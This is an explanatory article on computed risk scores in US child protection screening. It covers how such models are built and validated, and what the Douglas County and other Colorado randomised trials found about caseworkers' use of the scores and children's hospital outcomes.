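# Caseworkers and risk scores in child protection: what field experiments show

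## How a report becomes a decision, and what a risk score adds

Child protection agencies are public bodies that respond when someone suspects a parent or carer of abusing or neglecting a child. Most of the experiments took place in the United States, where states and counties run these agencies. In the fiscal year ending in September 2024, they received 4.365 million reports, called referrals, and sent 47.1 per cent of them on for an investigation or a milder response. These figures come from Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the federal statistics in the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment* series. Since 2016, staff at some agencies have seen a computed risk score when choosing which referrals to investigate. The score usually runs from 1 to 20 and ranks a child's predicted chance of entering foster care within two years.

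Both kinds of mistake do harm. A needless investigation intrudes on a family. About 37 per cent of American children go through an investigation before adulthood, according to a figure cited in *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026). A missed investigation can leave a child with the person harming them. Grimon and Mills calculated from Californian records that most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had appeared in an earlier referral that nobody investigated.

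### From the hotline to the home

Suppose a teacher calls a child protection hotline about Daniel, who is eight. Daniel is invented, but the procedure is the one used in the large Colorado county where Grimon and Mills ran a trial. He has come to school hungry three days in a row, and he has told the teacher that he looks after his four-year-old sister on nights when their mother goes out. The teacher is legally required to report suspected abuse or neglect, as are other school staff, police officers and doctors. People with this duty make three-quarters of the county's referrals.

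A hotline worker writes down the allegation. Like most referrals, Daniel's then goes to a decision team that meets the next weekday morning. The team has about five caseworkers, at least one of them a supervisor. One member looks up the family's records while another types notes into a shared document. They find two earlier referrals about the mother. The team talks until everyone agrees either to screen the referral in, which sends an investigator to the home, or to screen it out, which closes it without an investigation. If they screen it out, the agency may still offer the family a voluntary visit or service. Teams in this county screen in about 30 per cent of referrals. The families they screen out often never learn that anyone reported them.

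If the team screens Daniel's referral in, a single caseworker, the investigator, takes over the decision. The investigator visits the home and speaks to the children, the adults and the teacher. Within 60 days, the investigator must complete forms on the family's strengths and weaknesses and on the danger to the children. The investigator also decides whether the evidence supports the allegation, whether to recommend voluntary or compulsory services and, in extreme cases, whether to seek placement, the removal of the children into foster care. Placement is rare. About 2 per cent of the children in the trial were placed during it. Other agencies divide the work differently. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener and a supervisor make the screening decision without a team, and a judge orders any removal (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

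The score is used only in the team meeting. After somebody reads the allegation aloud, the supervisor usually opens the tool, which shows a score for each child and displays the highest in the household most prominently. If Daniel has a 15 and his sister a 12, the 15 is the more prominent. In this county, a score of 1 meant a less than half a per cent chance of placement within two years, a 15 meant 14 per cent, and a 20 meant 48 per cent. The percentages were on the screen, but the teams seem to have discussed only the 1-to-20 score. That matters a little, because a 15 sounds close to a 20 but the predicted chance of placement is less than a third as large. The investigator does not get the score. It also can't help with emergencies where the computer matches new referrals to old records overnight, as in neighbouring systems in Colorado, because the score arrives a day late.

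### How the score is built

Daniel's score of 15 is based on old records about other children. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes how a tool was built for a wealthy suburb of Denver, and the tool in Daniel's county was built in much the same way. The researchers started with 221,519 rows of data, one for each child on each referral in the Denver area and Larimer County between January 2015 and September 2016. For each row, they computed predictors from the information in the state's databases at the time: the ages of the people in the household, counts of referrals and placements over the previous 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, whether the adults had been in foster care as children, and the family's history with public benefits. They removed 41 predictors related to race and used the remaining 460 to predict placement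 within 24 months.

They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning many predictors into one probability. It multiplies each predictor x by a weight b, adds the products into a total z, and converts the total into a probability p:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₆₀x₄₆₀

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The conversion keeps p between 0 and 1. In an invented example, a total of −3 gives a probability of about 5 per cent. If one more recent referral adds 0.8 to the total, the probability rises to about 10 per cent.

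With so many predictors, ordinary fitting would give weight to chance patterns in the old data that will not recur. The builders therefore used a regularised version, the LASSO, which chooses weights that fit past outcomes well while capping the sum of their absolute sizes. The cap forces many weights to exactly zero, which shortens the formula. The builders fitted the weights on about 70 per cent of the rows and tested them on the rest. XGBoost, a more flexible method that combines many small decision trees, predicted better in that test, but they kept the LASSO because it was easier to deploy and interpret.

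In the last step, the builders turned the predicted probabilities into scores by ranking them from lowest to highest and dividing them into twenty bins of equal size. The lowest 5 per cent receive a 1 and the highest 5 per cent a 20. A score is therefore a rank within a reference population. Vaithianathan and colleagues set their cut-offs using the whole greater Denver area, so Douglas County, where families are richer and lower-risk, has a disproportionate number of low scores.

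Grimon and Mills report that the model in their county ranks children by risk with an "area under the curve" of 0.76. This means that if one picks at random a child who later entered foster care and another who did not, the first child has the higher predicted risk about 76 times in 100, compared with 50 if the ranking were random.

Daniel's score of 15 does not reflect what he told his teacher, because the text of a new referral does not reach the servers that compute the score. The model in his county relies mainly on the household's past involvement with the agency. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse may therefore score low, although state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history may score high when the new allegation, even if true, would not legally amount to abuse or neglect. Caseworkers have the allegation, and they could also have looked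 up almost all the information that the score summarizes.

Agencies had summaries of a kind before computed risk scores. About two-thirds of American states use some version of Structured Decision Making, a family of checklists in which a caseworker answers a fixed set of questions, each answer carries points, and the total gives a risk level. These checklists are also statistical tools, whose designers sampled thousands of cases and examined hundreds of possible risk factors, according to the Nebraska Supreme Court's *BENCH CARD*, a short guide for judges. Because a person has to fill in a checklist, it must be short, some of its questions call for opinion, and a caseworker can get it wrong by rushing or on purpose. A computed score draws hundreds of predictors straight from the database. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, agencies have also almost never validated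 their manual tools on local families.

Allegheny County also cites a 2018 Californian study by Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, which compared the 7 per cent of children with the highest computed risk with an equally large group whom the checklist rated very high. In the computed-risk group, 74.9 per cent entered foster care, compared with 50.3 per cent of the checklist group. The computed-risk group also had more children with three or more further referrals (29.5 against 12.7 per cent) and more with a confirmed allegation (33.0 against 12.8 per cent). These gaps are wide, even considering that Putnam-Hornstein has helped to develop computed scores and the county is defending its own tool. But all three outcomes are taken from an agency's own records.

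### The trouble with predicting placement

A model fitted to past placements predicts an agency's decisions, and it predicts danger to the child only to the extent that those decisions were based on danger. If caseworkers and judges in 2015 removed poor children more readily than rich children who were equally unsafe, the model's scores will reproduce that difference. The choice of predictors adds to this concern. In the Douglas County model, 218 of the 460 predictors record participation in public benefit programmes, which well-off families seldom need. There may also be a feedback loop, in which many past investigations produce a high score and the high score leads to another investigation. Anyone who accepts the view in the ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021) that, for Black and Indigenous families, child welfare works as "a family regulation system" will consider this a nearly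 decisive objection to such models.

Vaithianathan and colleagues, who build these models, concede that placement is a "proxy" for a broader set of harms. Grimon and Mills defend it as one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own records. The obvious alternative, predicting re-referral (a later referral about the same child), is worse. Allegheny's first model predicted both, but the county dropped re-referral because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

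A better reply needs evidence from outside the agency. In 2020 Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues linked risk scores for 47,305 children in Allegheny County to records of their visits to the children's hospital in Pittsburgh (*Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*). They compared the 5 per cent of children with the highest scores with the half who had the lowest. The high-scoring children went to hospital for injuries of any cause at a rate of 14.5 per 1,000, against 4.9 per 1,000 for the low-scoring children. For injuries linked to abuse the rates were 2.0 and 0.2, and for suicide attempts and self-harm they were 1.0 and 0.1. The same comparison for cancer, run as a placebo test, found no association between scores and hospital visits. There should have been one if the score merely picked out families who use hospitals more or whose records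 are easier to match.

This is a good answer to the charge that the score measures only the agency's habits, but a weaker answer to the charge of bias, because a score can track injury on average and still overstate the danger to some groups. The Douglas County team took children who later suffered a severe, near-fatal or fatal incident and looked at their scores from referrals more than 60 days earlier. About 27 per cent of the incidents involved a child with a previous score of 19 or 20, the top tenth of the scale. One tenth is too low a benchmark for that figure, because the team used each child's highest earlier score, and children with many referrals had more chances to reach the top. Children who had scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as the others to have a fatal or near-fatal case. The ratio was 5.63 for Hispanic children and only 1.40 for Black children. The team points out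 that the numbers are small and the differences between groups could be due to chance, but the validation is weakest for Black children, one of the groups critics worry about most.

### Two different claims about people and scores

Nothing so far shows that a score improves a decision. A team might ignore the score or follow it in the wrong cases. Testing whether it helps requires comparing three arrangements: caseworkers deciding alone, caseworkers deciding with the score, and an algorithm-only rule that screens in the highest-scoring children.

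People often confuse two claims about risk scores. The first is that the score improves human decisions, which compares caseworkers who have it with caseworkers who do not. The second, complementarity, is a stronger claim that caseworkers with the score do better than both caseworkers without it and a rule that uses the algorithm alone.

In a hypothetical example, two counties each have 1,000 referred children. In each county, 100 of those children are in serious danger, and the county can investigate 300.

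| Who decides | County A: endangered children investigated | County B: endangered children investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 50 | 50 |
| Caseworkers with the score | 62 | 76 |
| Score alone | 70 | 70 |

The score improves caseworkers' decisions in both counties. In County A, caseworkers using the score find 62 endangered children, but the score alone would have found 70. Their decisions have moved part of the way towards the score, and when they override it they are wrong more often than right. In County B, caseworkers follow the score for most families and override it when they know something it leaves out, such as a serious first allegation. They find more endangered children than either caseworkers alone or the score alone. Every arrangement uses the same 300 investigations, so each additional endangered child found also means one fewer needless investigation.

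The usual experiment compares only the first two rows, so it would show success in both counties but not the difference between them. Grimon and Mills considered including a group of families for whom the score alone would decide, but found this legally and practically impossible. The third row therefore has to be estimated, using assumptions that random assignment does not guarantee.

An investigation is worth making when it changes something, so the right aim may be to find the children whom a visit would help most, who are not always those at highest risk. One more visit may do little for a family already under close supervision but a lot for a family whose circumstances have just collapsed. Caseworkers can at least try to judge what a visit would achieve, whereas the score only ranks levels of risk.

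### Outcomes that nobody sees

The table also assumes that somebody knows which 100 children are in danger, but in practice nobody does. If the team screens Daniel's referral out and he breaks an arm at home three months later, nobody can be sure that an investigation would have prevented it. If the team screens him in and nothing bad follows, the visit may have protected him, or there may have been nothing to prevent. The team sees only what happens after the decision it made, not what would have happened after the other one. Placement is an especially poor guide to danger, because screening a referral out makes placement less likely however dangerous the home is.

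Re-referrals are also a flawed measure because they can fall either when a child suffers less harm or when fewer people observe the family. An investigation can bring caseworkers, counsellors and doctors into regular contact with a family, and many of them must by law report suspected abuse or neglect. Daniel might be re-referred more often after a visit because more people now see him, even if he is safer. A family that moves away, or stops going to school and the clinic, is re-referred less often.

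Hospital records avoid some of this problem, since a child with a broken arm usually goes to a hospital whether or not the agency knows the family. But an investigator may send a child to a doctor for an untreated condition. That raises the count of visits for a good reason, so Grimon and Mills start counting 30 days after a family enters their study. Much neglect never leads to a hospital visit, and the most serious kinds of visit are rare, so a study needs thousands of children to detect a change in them.

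No method can show what would have happened to Daniel if the decision had been different, but researchers can compare groups. In a randomised trial, they choose at random which families or teams have the score available. With enough families or teams, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody recorded. If injuries later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference is an effect of the score. Researchers have run such trials in two Colorado counties and in Northampton County, Pennsylvania.

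In a natural experiment, an accident or a rule determines which decisions are made with the score. If a software fault hides the score for a month, researchers can compare that month's decisions with those made when the score was visible, provided that the month was otherwise ordinary. Because they didn't assign the score at random, as they would in a trial, they have to persuade the reader that the fault produced groups as comparable as random assignment would have.

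Staff do not always look at a score that is available. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, teams mentioned the score in their notes in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could have opened it. Teams may skip the score precisely when a referral is obvious, so dropping the other cases could leave groups that are no longer alike. Researchers therefore usually estimate the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of making the score available whether or not staff look at it. This is smaller than the effect of looking. If reading the score prevented 10 injuries per 1,000 children and teams read it 73 per cent of the time, the intention-to-treat effect would be 7.3 per 1,000. The intention-to-treat effect is also more useful to an agency that can supply a tool but does not compel staff to use it.

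### Where the scores are in use

Counties adopted risk scores first. Allegheny County began using them in 2016, and FREOPP, a think tank that favours the tools, lists Northampton County in Pennsylvania, Arapahoe, Douglas and Larimer counties in Colorado, and Los Angeles County among the users in 2026. Los Angeles gives its scores to supervisors of investigations that are already open. Idaho runs a statewide model for both intake and the supervision of investigations. Some states have held off because they fear bias. The federal Justice Department scrutinised Allegheny's tool after the Associated Press reported possible problems in 2022 (Route Fifty, *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare*, 2026). The county replied that the evidence pointed to smaller racial disparities in screening and that staff make the final decisions.

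Federal policy now firmly favours automated risk models. In *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), published in March, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the part of the federal health department responsible for child welfare, urged agencies to replace slow and error-prone checklists with these models. ACF says trials and other studies show that the tools have "the potential to improve child safety", save staff time and reduce disparities. In May it opened a competition for pilot grants, announced in *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026). The terms, set out in *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), require each project to keep monitoring its model. ACF also expects agencies to explain how they will set risk thresholds and leave room for staff to override them.

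According to StateScoop, ten jurisdictions won about $600,000 each for three-year pilots expected to start on September 30: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee Creek Nation. Their plans can extend well beyond the hotline. *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (Nebraska DHHS, 2026) describes an in-house system intended to inform decisions about placement, returning children to their parents and continuing services. The two Colorado trials tested a score only for choosing which referrals to investigate.

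## Douglas County, Colorado: a trial that moved decisions little

Before Douglas County gave its staff a risk score, the tool's builders, Vaithianathan and colleagues, calculated the scores that referrals from January 2016 to April 2017 would have received. Caseworkers had screened in 46 per cent of the children with a score of 1, the lowest, and only 0.3 per cent of those children entered foster care within two years. They had screened out more than 40 per cent of the children with a score of 20, and 27 per cent of those were referred again and entered foster care within two years. Shifting some investigations from low-scoring to high-scoring children therefore looked likely to do some good. The county introduced the tool in a randomised trial in February 2019, but teams that had the score made nearly the same decisions as teams that did not.

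### A score at the end of the meeting

The county's tool, the Douglas County Decision Aide, is the 460-predictor model built with records from the Denver area. Vaithianathan and colleagues list Douglas among the eleven counties in their data, but Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, say the training data excluded it. At the time of the trial, a child who scored below 9 had less than a 5 per cent chance of placement within two years, and a child who scored 20 had a 35 per cent chance.

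Douglas had the lowest poverty rate in Colorado, 3.7 per cent, so the many predictors about public benefits probably had no data for much of the county. The score must therefore have depended mostly on earlier contact with the agency. Another 26 predictors come from the new referral, but they cover only who appears in it and in what role, not what the caller alleges.

Colorado requires counties to use decision teams called RED teams, short for "read, evaluate, direct". In Douglas County, two or three teams met each morning to review the previous day's referrals. Their members changed daily and came from a pool of about 30 caseworkers and 10 supervisors and managers. Teams handled about 85 per cent of referrals. The rest included emergencies, so the trial did not cover the most urgent cases.

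The county considered whether to show teams the score before or after they discussed a referral. Seeing it first might save time and make a team less inclined to look only for evidence that fitted its first impression. But staff worried that a team that saw a high score first would screen the referral in without further thought. In a four-week rehearsal, teams saw the score before the discussion in the first half and after a preliminary decision in the second. The county chose the later timing. Teams would read the family's history and the new report, discuss the referral and reach a decision, then open the tool and reconsider. Investigators did not see the score because the county feared it would interfere with their clinical judgement.

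About three months before launch, staff had also practised on recent referrals. They decided first, then saw the score, and then learnt what had happened to the family since. Vaithianathan and colleagues report a strong consensus that the scores made teams look beyond the allegation and think more critically. But the sessions were a poor guide to everyday work, because staff learnt the outcome of each case within the session, which never happens at work, and the people running the sessions had built the tool.

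### What the trial found

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who had no part in building the tool, ran the trial. They presented a draft at the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2022) and published the newest version in the *Journal of Human Resources* in 2025. Each morning, before the teams met, an administrator used an online randomiser to decide which teams would have the score. The other teams worked as usual. The researchers asked whether the score changed the decision to investigate, the time each decision took, and later re-referrals and placements, according to an abstract in the American Economic Association conference programme *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024).

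Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three of the trial's authors, call the score's overall impact on decisions "unexpectedly modest". Teams with the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk referrals but "no less likely to screen out low-risk cases", which leaves open whether they screened out more of them. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that staff were more afraid of missing a child in danger than of making a needless visit. That explanation makes sense only if low scores did not lead to many extra closures. If so, the score added a few investigations of high-risk referrals and did little to reduce the many investigations of low-risk ones.

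The county's rules could have produced the same pattern. Managers were to review a recommendation to screen out a high-scoring referral in real time, but they would look at decisions to screen in low-scoring referrals only in a periodic review afterwards. A team that wanted to avoid questions therefore had much more reason to follow a score of 19 than a score of 2. In the recordings, one team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision to screen out a referral "because of the score".

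A 2023 draft of the trial paper also estimated that the score cut the time spent on each referral by about 5 per cent, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which uses a similar tool and has reason to welcome the result. Teams spent about 12 minutes on a referral, so the saving would be about 36 seconds, or three minutes in a meeting with five referrals. It is odd that an extra step at the end of the discussion would save time, but perhaps teams finish sooner when the score agrees with them.

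The trial could have ruled out a large change in the county's decisions overall, but an effect limited to the highest or lowest scores would have had to be large to be measured well. Two or three teams a morning, with about five referrals each, would get through very roughly 3,000 referrals in a year. With half of them in each group, a trial of that size would usually detect a change of 5 percentage points in the overall share screened in. Among the tenth of referrals with the highest scores, the change would need to be about 15 points.

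The COVID-19 pandemic also makes the trial's results harder to interpret. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a page by the tool's developers, describes a year-long trial that began in February 2019. On that schedule, teams made nearly all their decisions before the pandemic, but re-referrals and placements have to be tracked for longer. Children referred late in 2019 were still within any reasonable follow-up period when schools, which had been making 23 per cent of the county's referrals, closed in the spring of 2020. The closures affected both groups alike and so should not have favoured either, but with fewer reports, a difference between the groups was harder to detect. The teams also moved to virtual meetings, which makes it less certain that findings from people sitting round one screen still apply.

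### One family, several draws

The randomiser picked teams, not families. Each time somebody reported a family, the referral went to whichever team was handling it that morning, and that team might or might not have the score. Suppose that Daniel's household had lived in Douglas County and that all three referrals about it had come during the trial. If the odds were even, the chance that at least one of the three teams saw a score is 87.5 per cent. In general, after n referrals it is

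1 − (1/2)ⁿ

| Referrals so far | Chance that some team has seen a score | The same chance, if the first team had no score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 75% |
| 4 | 93.75% | 87.5% |

The last column matters most for outcomes such as placement. Researchers might compare what happened to children in families whose first team had the score with what happened to children in families whose first team did not. By the third referral, three-quarters of the families in the second group would also have had at least one decision made by a team with the score.

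The share of the effect that this hides depends on how the score helps. If it helps only once, because a single scored decision brings the family the attention it needs, the comparison measures a quarter of the true effect for families with three referrals, since 100 per cent of one group and 75 per cent of the other have benefited. If each scored decision helps these families by the same amount, the comparison measures the benefit of one decision, because both groups receive one further scored decision on average, whereas permanent use of the tool would bring the benefit of three. Either way, a tool that protected children could look nearly useless. Grimon and Mills avoided the problem in the other Colorado county by randomising households.

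The blurring is worst for families with high scores, who matter most to the question, because repeated referrals contribute to a high score. On the recordings, a caseworker mentions a referral with 29 "priors", or earlier contacts.

Decisions about single referrals are less affected, since each referral goes to a team that either has the score or does not. But the same forty or so people staffed both kinds of team. Someone who learnt on Monday that the tool gives high scores to families with long histories could use that lesson on Tuesday without the tool. When a score was missing because a referral had arrived after 5 pm, the teams guessed what it would have been. Such learning and guessing make the unscored teams behave more like the scored ones, which shrinks the difference between them. Referrals in the same meeting also share one draw and one set of people, so researchers learn less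 from five referrals in one meeting than from five in separate meetings.

These problems give some reason to think the trial understated what the score can do, especially for children's later outcomes, but they don't justify assuming a large hidden effect on decisions. The recordings are more helpful for judging how the score affected decisions.

### What teams did when the score appeared

The county filmed 52 team meetings for the researchers, and 41 of the recordings were usable. They cover 207 referrals, some of which went to teams that had the score. Eiermann and colleagues had assistants transcribe the meetings and time each stage, then sorted the caseworkers' remarks into themes. Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on a referral, including 3 on the family's history, 4.5 on the new report and just under 3 on the first discussion. The total ranged from one minute to 40.

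After three hours of training, the caseworkers still knew little about the tool. One said only that a high score meant "there's a lot of risk factors". Others admitted they had not read the training materials or did not know which records the score used.

When the score agreed with the decision a team had just reached, the team welcomed it and went on to the next referral. One caseworker said that if the score supports your decision, "you're good". Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that agreed with their decision.

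Scores in the middle of the scale annoyed people because the teams had to decide whether to investigate, and these scores seemed to favour neither choice. One team that could not decide whether a complicated referral justified an investigation opened the tool and found an 8, which did not help. A caseworker called a score of 12 on another referral "a very neutral number", and another caseworker called such scores useless.

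But scores in the middle of this scale were informative. An 8 meant a less than 5 per cent chance of placement, at most a seventh of the chance for a child with a 20. A 12 ranked the child above at least 55 per cent of referred children in the Denver area, and above an even larger share in Douglas, where low scores were more common. The county had historically screened in 60 to 70 per cent of its referrals. If it had investigated the same number and chosen them purely by score, the cut-off would have been at 9 or lower. A 12 would then have been a reason to investigate, though an 8 may have been too close to the cut-off to help the teams decide. The tool displayed the predicted placement rate beside each score, but the teams discussed only the score and never worked out a cut-off of their own. They were therefore ignoring the score in many of the cases where they were least sure what to do.

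Teams talked longest when the score conflicted with their own judgement. Some teams had made a game of guessing the score before they opened the tool. One caseworker guessed 8, learnt that the score was 15, and asked whether the family had much history. After hearing that it was not too bad, the caseworker said "I'm gonna stick with 8". When the score conflicted with a team's decision, the team usually kept the decision and looked for what was wrong with the score.

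They often argued that the score gave too much weight to the past. One team wanted to investigate because a child had been hurt in a fight with their mother. A caseworker pointed out that, without the family's earlier record, the score for the same injury "would be a 1". Another team used the same argument to screen out a referral with a score of 19, because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns.

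Teams also suspected that particular risk factors raised the score too much. In one case the report alleged that the parents abused alcohol but added that they had been sober for two weeks. The team decided that the score was too high "probably because of the alcohol". That guess may have been wrong, because Vaithianathan and colleagues' overview of the predictors includes no measure of drinking, although the stated reasons for past referrals might have captured some of it. Caseworkers also talked as if the parents' criminal records affected the score, but the model did not use them.

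The remaining arguments were about context that the database lacks. One team thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent the child did not stay with overnight. The new report concerned a step-parent the child lived with part of the time. In four cases, teams justified screening out by noting that the family was already seeing a social worker or that a parent had already been referred to a substance abuse counsellor. State rules allowed caseworkers to deal with a new concern within an open assessment.

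A high score changed the decision in only two cases. One referral alleged physical abuse but lacked crucial details, and the team had decided to screen it out. After seeing the score of 16, a caseworker brought up the child's lacerations again. They might have come from scratching, but nobody could rule out abuse, so the team reversed its decision. The team had decided to close the other referral, which alleged sexual abuse, because the child already had an open one. After seeing the score of 20, a caseworker felt uncomfortable with closing it, and the team asked the colleagues handling the open referral to investigate the two together. Both changes were towards investigating, the same direction as the trial's results.

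### How much two changed decisions prove

Eiermann and colleagues supported their reading of the transcripts with a logistic regression of the teams' decisions on the scores. The coefficient was −0.02 (standard error 0.04), so each additional point on the scale was associated with about 2 per cent lower odds of an investigation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They consider this confirmation that the scores rarely led caseworkers to reconsider.

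That is more than the regression can support. It draws on at most 207 referrals, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to +0.06 per point. If teams screened in 60 per cent of referrals with a score of 5, they could have screened in anywhere from 36 to 73 per cent of those with a score of 15.

The main problem is that the regression is observational, which more data would not fix. Teams read the family's history before they see the score, and the score summarises much of the same history, so they could easily screen in more high-scoring families without being influenced by the score. The regression could also hide a real effect. If teams without the score tended to close referrals about families with long histories, because another caseworker was often visiting them already, a score that led those teams to investigate more of these families might produce the flat line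 that Eiermann and colleagues found. The trial's random draw avoids both errors.

The count of changed decisions is better evidence, because the transcripts record the team's decision both before and after it saw the score. But only two decisions changed, so the rate is imprecise. If about 100 of the 207 referrals went to teams with the score, two changes make 2 per cent, and the true rate could be as high as 7 per cent. The count also leaves out any influence the score had before it appeared. A caseworker who expected a score of 19, and questions from a manager, might argue for an investigation from the start, and the transcript would show only that the team's decision matched the score.

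The recordings come from soon after the launch, when staff barely knew the tool. With practice they might have come to trust it more or stopped opening it. They also knew that researchers were filming them, and one remarked on it. Eiermann and colleagues doubt that this made people guarded, since they chatted freely about their private lives and had not been told what questions the researchers would ask. If filming had an effect, it probably made teams consult the score more dutifully and defend their decisions at greater length. It seems unlikely that filming reduced a large influence to two changed decisions. The trial and the transcripts have opposite weaknesses, and both suggest a small effect.

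### Bias, or facts the score lacks?

The caseworkers may have been protecting their first opinion, since they accepted every score that agreed with them and found fault with scores that did not. If the score is unreliable because it ignores the current allegation, it is just as unreliable when it agrees with the caseworkers. A family with no record may get a 1 mainly because the database contains so little about it, which should worry a team that is about to screen the referral out. Showing the score only after everyone had committed to a decision probably made this worse.

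On the other hand, the caseworkers were right that the score leaves out the allegation. They had been taught this in training, and also that a score does not show whether a referral meets the threshold for opening a case. They had also just read much of the history on which the score is based. If they had weighed that history properly, the score should have changed their minds only occasionally. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that Fitzpatrick and colleagues saw staff rely less on the score when they had better information from other sources, which is a sensible way to use it.

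A reason for discounting a score is sound if it separates the child from other children with the same score. Suppose that 35 of 100 children with a score of 20 will enter foster care, and that the accused adult has moved out in the cases of 30 per cent of the children who will stay at home but only 10 per cent of those who will be placed. That is about 20 children in the first group and 3 or 4 in the second, so a child in whose case the adult has moved out has about a 15 per cent chance of placement, not 35. A team that knows the adult has moved out is right to discount the score. If this were equally common in both groups, the chance would still be 35 per cent and the team would have no reason to discount the score.

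The step-parent case passes this test fairly well, because the score counted allegations against an adult who was no longer the main concern. The argument that a family's troubles are in the past does badly. Most children who score 19 come from families with a history, much of which the agency will have already investigated. The model was trained on such families, so their placement rate already reflects those earlier investigations. The case involving two weeks of sobriety is harder to judge, but the team discounted the score because of a theory about how it worked, which nobody in the room could check.

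The social worker's existing visits are a different sort of reason to screen the referral out, because they affect what another investigation would achieve. A caseworker can accept that the score of 19 is accurate and still reasonably screen the referral out.

The teams had both good and bad reasons for discounting high scores, and they seem to have found both equally convincing. The historical figures do not show which kind was more common. Caseworkers had screened out more than 40 per cent of children with a score of 20, but nearly three-quarters of those children did not come back and enter foster care within two years. Caseworkers may have closed some of these cases because of facts that the score leaves out. The transcript study ends with the teams' decisions, so to find out, researchers would have to follow the children whose high scores teams explained away and see whether they came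 to less harm than other children with the same scores.

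## A second Colorado trial: fewer children in hospital

Teams in Douglas County found reasons to discount many high scores, and nobody followed the children to find out whether the teams were right. Grimon and Mills's trial in a larger Colorado county (the setting for Daniel's invented referral) is a better test, because they linked the county's referrals to hospital records from the whole state. In the February 2026 version of their paper, children whose teams could see the score had fewer hospital visits of the kinds that suggest maltreatment. Yet those teams investigated no more families than teams without the score, and no more of the families with high scores. The result is encouraging, but it only just passes the usual statistical tests, and parts of it have changed from draft to draft.

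### One draw per household

The trial ran from 1 November 2020 to 29 March 2022. When a household first appeared, a computer randomly decided whether the tool would show scores for it, and that decision applied to every later referral. The tool therefore showed no scores for control families until the trial ended, which the Douglas County design could not ensure. Households are hard to define when parents separate and families share homes, so the computer randomly assigned each mother to a group and put all her children in the same one. Meetings about control families differed from the others only in that the tool showed no scores.

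The county received 8,309 referrals naming 7,723 children during the trial. The analysis covers 4,681 of those children, on 2,832 referrals. The tool had no scores for most emergencies or for referrals that arrived overnight. Grimon and Mills also left out children with a sibling already in the trial, and children from a pilot phase whose scores the teams might have remembered. Managers encouraged teams to use the tool but did not check whether they did.

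The random assignment went wrong twice. In the first months a coding error overwrote the status of some households, and Grimon and Mills dropped the 238 children affected. The attempt to fix the error in March 2021 then caused new trouble. Children with no mother on record now received a status one at a time, and if any child in the family drew the score, the whole family got it. Three such siblings should have had a 1/2 chance of landing in the control group, but their chance fell to

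(1/2)³ = 1/8

Large families without a recorded mother therefore ended up mostly in the group with scores, which held 55 per cent of all children. The same rule moved another 80 children from the control group to that group when families recombined.

These errors are less serious than they look. For the 843 children with no recorded mother, assignment was still random among sibling groups of the same size, so Grimon and Mills adjust for group size. They also count as controls the 80 children who switched, which should make the score's effect look smaller than it is.

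### Building the harm index

Visits that doctors attribute to maltreatment are too rare to study alone. In the January 2025 draft, there were about 13 of them per 1,000 control children. Grimon and Mills therefore combined six kinds of visit into a harm index. Starting 30 days after a child's first referral in the trial, they counted the child's

- high-priority visits (emergency, urgent or trauma)
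- visits with an injury
- avoidable emergency visits, such as an asthma attack that regular treatment would have prevented
- visits for exposure to drugs or other substances
- visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment
- visits for intentional injury, meaning assault or self-harm.

A simple total would consist mostly of high-priority visits, which are common. Each count is therefore put on a common scale. If child i made y visits of kind k, and the control group's counts of that kind have mean m and standard deviation s, the standardised count is

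zᵢₖ = (yᵢₖ − mₖ) / sₖ

The child's six standardised counts are then averaged:

aᵢ = (zᵢ₁ + zᵢ₂ + … + zᵢ₆) / 6

Finally, the averages are rescaled in the same way, so that the control group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lower index means less harm.

Dividing each count by its standard deviation gives rarer kinds of visit more weight in the index. Control children in the January 2025 draft averaged 0.21 injury visits and 0.013 visits with a maltreatment diagnosis. If visits occurred randomly and independently, the standard deviations would be roughly the square roots of those means, 0.46 and 0.11. One visit with a maltreatment diagnosis would then raise a child's index about four times as much as one injury visit, which seems reasonable. The six kinds of visit also overlap. If a child went to the emergency room with a broken arm, the trip would count as both an injury visit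 and a high-priority visit, so declines in all six counts are weaker evidence than six separate findings would be.

### What happened to the children

Having the score available lowered the average harm index by 0.05 standard deviations (standard error 0.025, p = 0.046). If the score had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about once in 22 trials. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.10 to almost zero.

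The effect of 0.05 is small partly because most referred children never have a hospital visit of these kinds, whatever the team decides. In the control group of the January 2025 draft, children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.34 higher than the others. The average effect of the score is about a seventh of that gap. If the whole effect came from the 73 per cent of cases where teams recorded the score, the average effect in those cases would be about 0.07.

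Injury admissions fell by 21 per cent, with a p-value of 0.068. The result is consistent with anything from a fall of about 44 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent.

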